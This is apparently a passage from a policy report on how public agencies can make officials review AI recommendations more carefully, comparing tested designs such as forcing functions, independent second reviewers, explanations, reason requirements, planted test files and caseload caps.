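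Better relationships would let oversight bodies examine more than one reviewer and one screen, but they would not answer Green's objection to agencies adopting unsuitable tools. An agency seeking approval could have to show whom officials can consult, how they report faults and whether affected people can respond before a decision takes effect. The Home Office's Helios system would have done badly on fault reporting, because border staff who found wrong records had no dedicated way to report them.

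## Interface and workload changes that have been tested

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it does not specify which designs achieve this. Researchers have tried changing when the recommendation appears, what accompanies it and how closely anyone checks the reviewer. Most of their participants were members of the public working on tasks with a known right answer.

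### Thinking before the advice appears

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed from medicine the *cognitive forcing function*, a step such as a checklist or a pause that interrupts habitual reasoning at the moment of decision. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the software based on a general view of it.

In one experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, and was wrong for three of every 12 meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only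 if they clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

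The forcing designs more than tripled correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the forcing designs must have done worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing designs reduce reliance on correct advice. An agency would gain from these designs only if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

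Participants found the forcing designs more complex but on average liked them only slightly less, and that difference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of dislike is that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. This correlation may arise because trusting people follow bad advice and give high ratings whatever the design. Either way, an agency that chooses an interface by staff satisfaction could pick one that lets more errors through.

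The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in effectiveness, but they would require different amounts of time and effort. For an official with 120 files a day, a 30-second wait adds up to an hour, unless the official reads the file while waiting. Answering before seeing the advice means making the whole decision unaided. In the alien-medicine puzzles described earlier, this added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure. Showing advice on request adds only one click, but an official who clicks straight away gets no benefit.

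Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference between people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who do not on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but both groups gained about equally on the simpler choice in the table.

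Committing to an answer can also make people resist good advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a recommendation appeared partway through a timed medical exercise, after many participants had answered. Participants corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers after seeing correct advice, though they also changed only two of about 31 right answers after seeing wrong advice.

Showing advice only on request may not remove its influence either. In two studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but almost never when they could ask an AI for advice. An official who is unsure should often ask for another document or put the case on hold, and having AI advice available could make officials less likely to do so.

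Incentives also affect what information people ask to see. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

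### Two people and no advice

If people handle an AI's advice badly even after forming their own view, an agency could stop showing it to them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and rearrest predictions. In the simulation, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them accept or reject it.

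The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People whose first view conflicted with correct advice adopted the advice only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. People who started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the same cases tend to mislead both people and software.

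Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses by about three to one. The advantage would disappear if each error the procedure added when the AI was wrong did three times as much harm as each error it prevented when the AI was right. An agency that relies on officials mainly to catch the software's serious mistakes should therefore be wary of the procedure.

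The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At 120 cases a day, that is 26 to 59 extra decisions, all made without help from the software. Results were best when the second person was a high performer, so an agency could reserve this role for senior staff.

In a thesis that draws on work with aviation experts, Zhang suggests a less drastic change. Software would support the steps leading up to a decision, such as comparing airports for a diverted flight, and would recommend an option only towards the end.

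### Explanations that make errors harder to reject

Agencies often add explanations so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 real proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons.

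Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Written reasons for the recommendations made evaluators more likely to follow them but did not improve the decisions.

In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than evaluators working alone. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version of their paper finds an improvement only for recommendations without explanations. The written explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, so evaluators turned down more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance.

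The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard because nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. But the pattern matters for public agencies, where a recommendation to reject may mean refusing a benefit. The Greek teachers described earlier likewise corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it.

Other experiments find that explanations make people agree with advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

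Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change, apparently because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations slowed decisions. Timing began only after the full text had appeared, so the measured times leave out some of the reading.

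Explanations can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was 49.8% before they saw it and 48.8% after.

Explanations can prompt more overrides without necessarily making them more accurate. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she", because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

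Professional users may want explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a prototype welcomed them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice the users accepted.

These results mostly concern text that argues for an answer. Explanations can still help when they make a recommendation easier to check. A link to the payslip behind an income figure lets an official do this in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about the claimant's income adds reading without giving them anything to check.

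### Reasons for both options, neither or a sample

An agency can also change when officials must give reasons. The Home Office's tools required them only when an official rejected a recommendation. The table compares the alternatives using the decision rule given at the start, with a loss of 10 units for either kind of mistake and 4 units of effort for writing reasons.

| Who must give reasons | Reject when chance of error exceeds | Time cost |
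|---|---|---|
| Officials who reject | 0.70 | Low, if rejections are rare |
| Officials who reject, and a random 10% of those who accept | 0.68 | Slightly higher |
| All officials | 0.50 | High |
| A random 10% of all officials' decisions | 0.50 | Low |
| Nobody | 0.50 | None |

Requiring officials to give reasons for a sample of acceptances hardly changes how much effort accepting a recommendation takes compared with rejecting it, because most acceptances still need no reasons. The main benefit would be that an official who accepts a recommendation without reading the file might have to defend that decision. The software would need to choose the sample after the official decides, or officials would read carefully only when they knew they had to give reasons.

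Requiring reasons for every decision removes the imbalance, but at one minute each, 120 files would take two hours, and officials would probably write standard phrases. Requiring none takes no time, but the agency then learns nothing about why officials reject recommendations. Requiring reasons for the same proportion of acceptances and rejections would keep some of that information and treat both decisions alike.

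These are untested predictions from a simple model. The closest experimental evidence concerns reasons written by software. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for good judgements.

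| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no arguments. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

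Two-sided arguments suit drafting tools, which could give a referee the best case for each outcome instead of one finished decision. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the researchers who ran the screening experiment propose testing a similar design. The referee would have at least twice as much argument to read, and a language model may produce a weak case for one side that makes the other look stronger than it is.

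### Warning officials that they will have to justify themselves

Telling officials in advance that they must justify their decisions should make them more careful, because they could be blamed for a file they did not read. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat repeated their experiment on Dutch teachers, telling randomly chosen participants that they would be held accountable, to see whether this reduced selective adherence. The abstract describes the design but gives no results. In the earlier pilot study by Mosier and colleagues, formal accountability made no significant difference.

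Being observed can also make people reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew the AI was 85% accurate. People with heightened concerns about how they looked to others followed it 4.5 percentage points less often and substituted their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Each substitution lowered the chance of a right answer by about 60 points, so overall accuracy would have fallen by nearly three points.

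An official who wants to seem independent could respond to a warning by rejecting recommendations that the file supports. An agency could reduce this risk by judging both acceptances and rejections on whether the file supports them. The warning takes no time, but the agency would need time for the audits that make it credible.

### Planted errors, as in airport security

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many countries therefore require *threat image projection*, in which software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack and measures their performance. Screeners who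 fall below the standard in a given month must retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among L shapes on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 screens with feedback, scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, helped students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. Students also searched for about 8% longer before deciding that a screen had no target.

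When students looked for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets directed attention towards similar shapes and did not make people inspect more of the screen. If an agency planted only files with missing documents, officials might therefore not get much better at noticing a wrongly calculated income.

The number of planted cases also matters. In the scattered version, planted targets raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. An office where 2.7% of recommendations are wrong would have to add about 36 faulty files to every 120 to reach 25%. A screener can examine a planted gun in seconds, but each of those files would need a full review.

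An agency can measure how often an official catches wrong recommendations by planting a few test files among the real ones. Three a day would add 2.5% to a workload of 120 files and give 60 tests in a 20-day month. If the official caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The agency could make the test files from closed cases by altering the recommendations. The software would have to identify each test before the official completed any rejection paperwork or anyone acted on an acceptance.

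Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, reports that as AI becomes more reliable, employers find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A reviewer who almost never sees an error has little to show for careful work. Planted cases would also address this problem, because they would let the agency measure and reward careful review even when real errors are rare.

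### Caseload caps, minimum times and the savings objection

A minimum review time stops officials from saving time by accepting a recommendation instantly, but it cannot make them read. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but participants could not see the recommendation until the wait ended, whereas a timer that only disables the accept button leaves the recommendation on the screen. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying people's responses did not stop them from missing rare targets. A fixed minimum also leaves less time for difficult files if officials must spend it on easy ones.

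A caseload cap gives officials more time for each file, but they may still use that time as they choose. In the hypothetical office described earlier, one official could fully check only 40 of the 120 files, so a cap of 40 would require three officials. The table is based on the assumption that full checks catch 80% of errors with either tool.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught by one official | Errors caught by three officials | Extra staff time per additional error caught |
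|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 of 12 | 9.6 of 12 | 2.5 hours |
| 2.7% | 0.9 of 3.2 | 2.6 of 3.2 | About 9 hours |

With the less accurate tool, the cap takes 2.5 hours of staff time for each error caught. That is worthwhile if missing the error would do more harm than losing those hours, as wrongly stopping someone's benefits easily could. With the better tool, catching each error takes almost four times as much staff time, and managers will be tempted to drop the cap. A cap may also fail to slow people down at first, since participants in the puzzle experiment kept working fast after the clock was removed.

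Software can still save time when staff review its recommendations carefully, though managers can object that such review removes the savings that justified it. The saving depends on how long a decision would take without the software. If an unaided decision takes 20 minutes, 120 cases would take 40 hours without software, 24 hours with a full 12-minute check of each recommendation and 8 hours with a four-minute glance. Careful review would save 16 hours, half as much as the glance.

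The objection applies much more strongly to asking officials to decide first, because they then do all the work the software was meant to save. An agency could limit that step to a random tenth of cases. If those took 22 minutes each, including a comparison with the recommendation, the total would rise from 24 hours to 26. The agency would also learn how often officials who have not seen the software's answer reach a different one.

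If properly checking a recommendation takes as long as deciding without one, as it may in Nevada's simplest appeals, the software saves time only if officials check less. In those cases, the agency's business case should include the cost of the errors they miss, including to the people affected.
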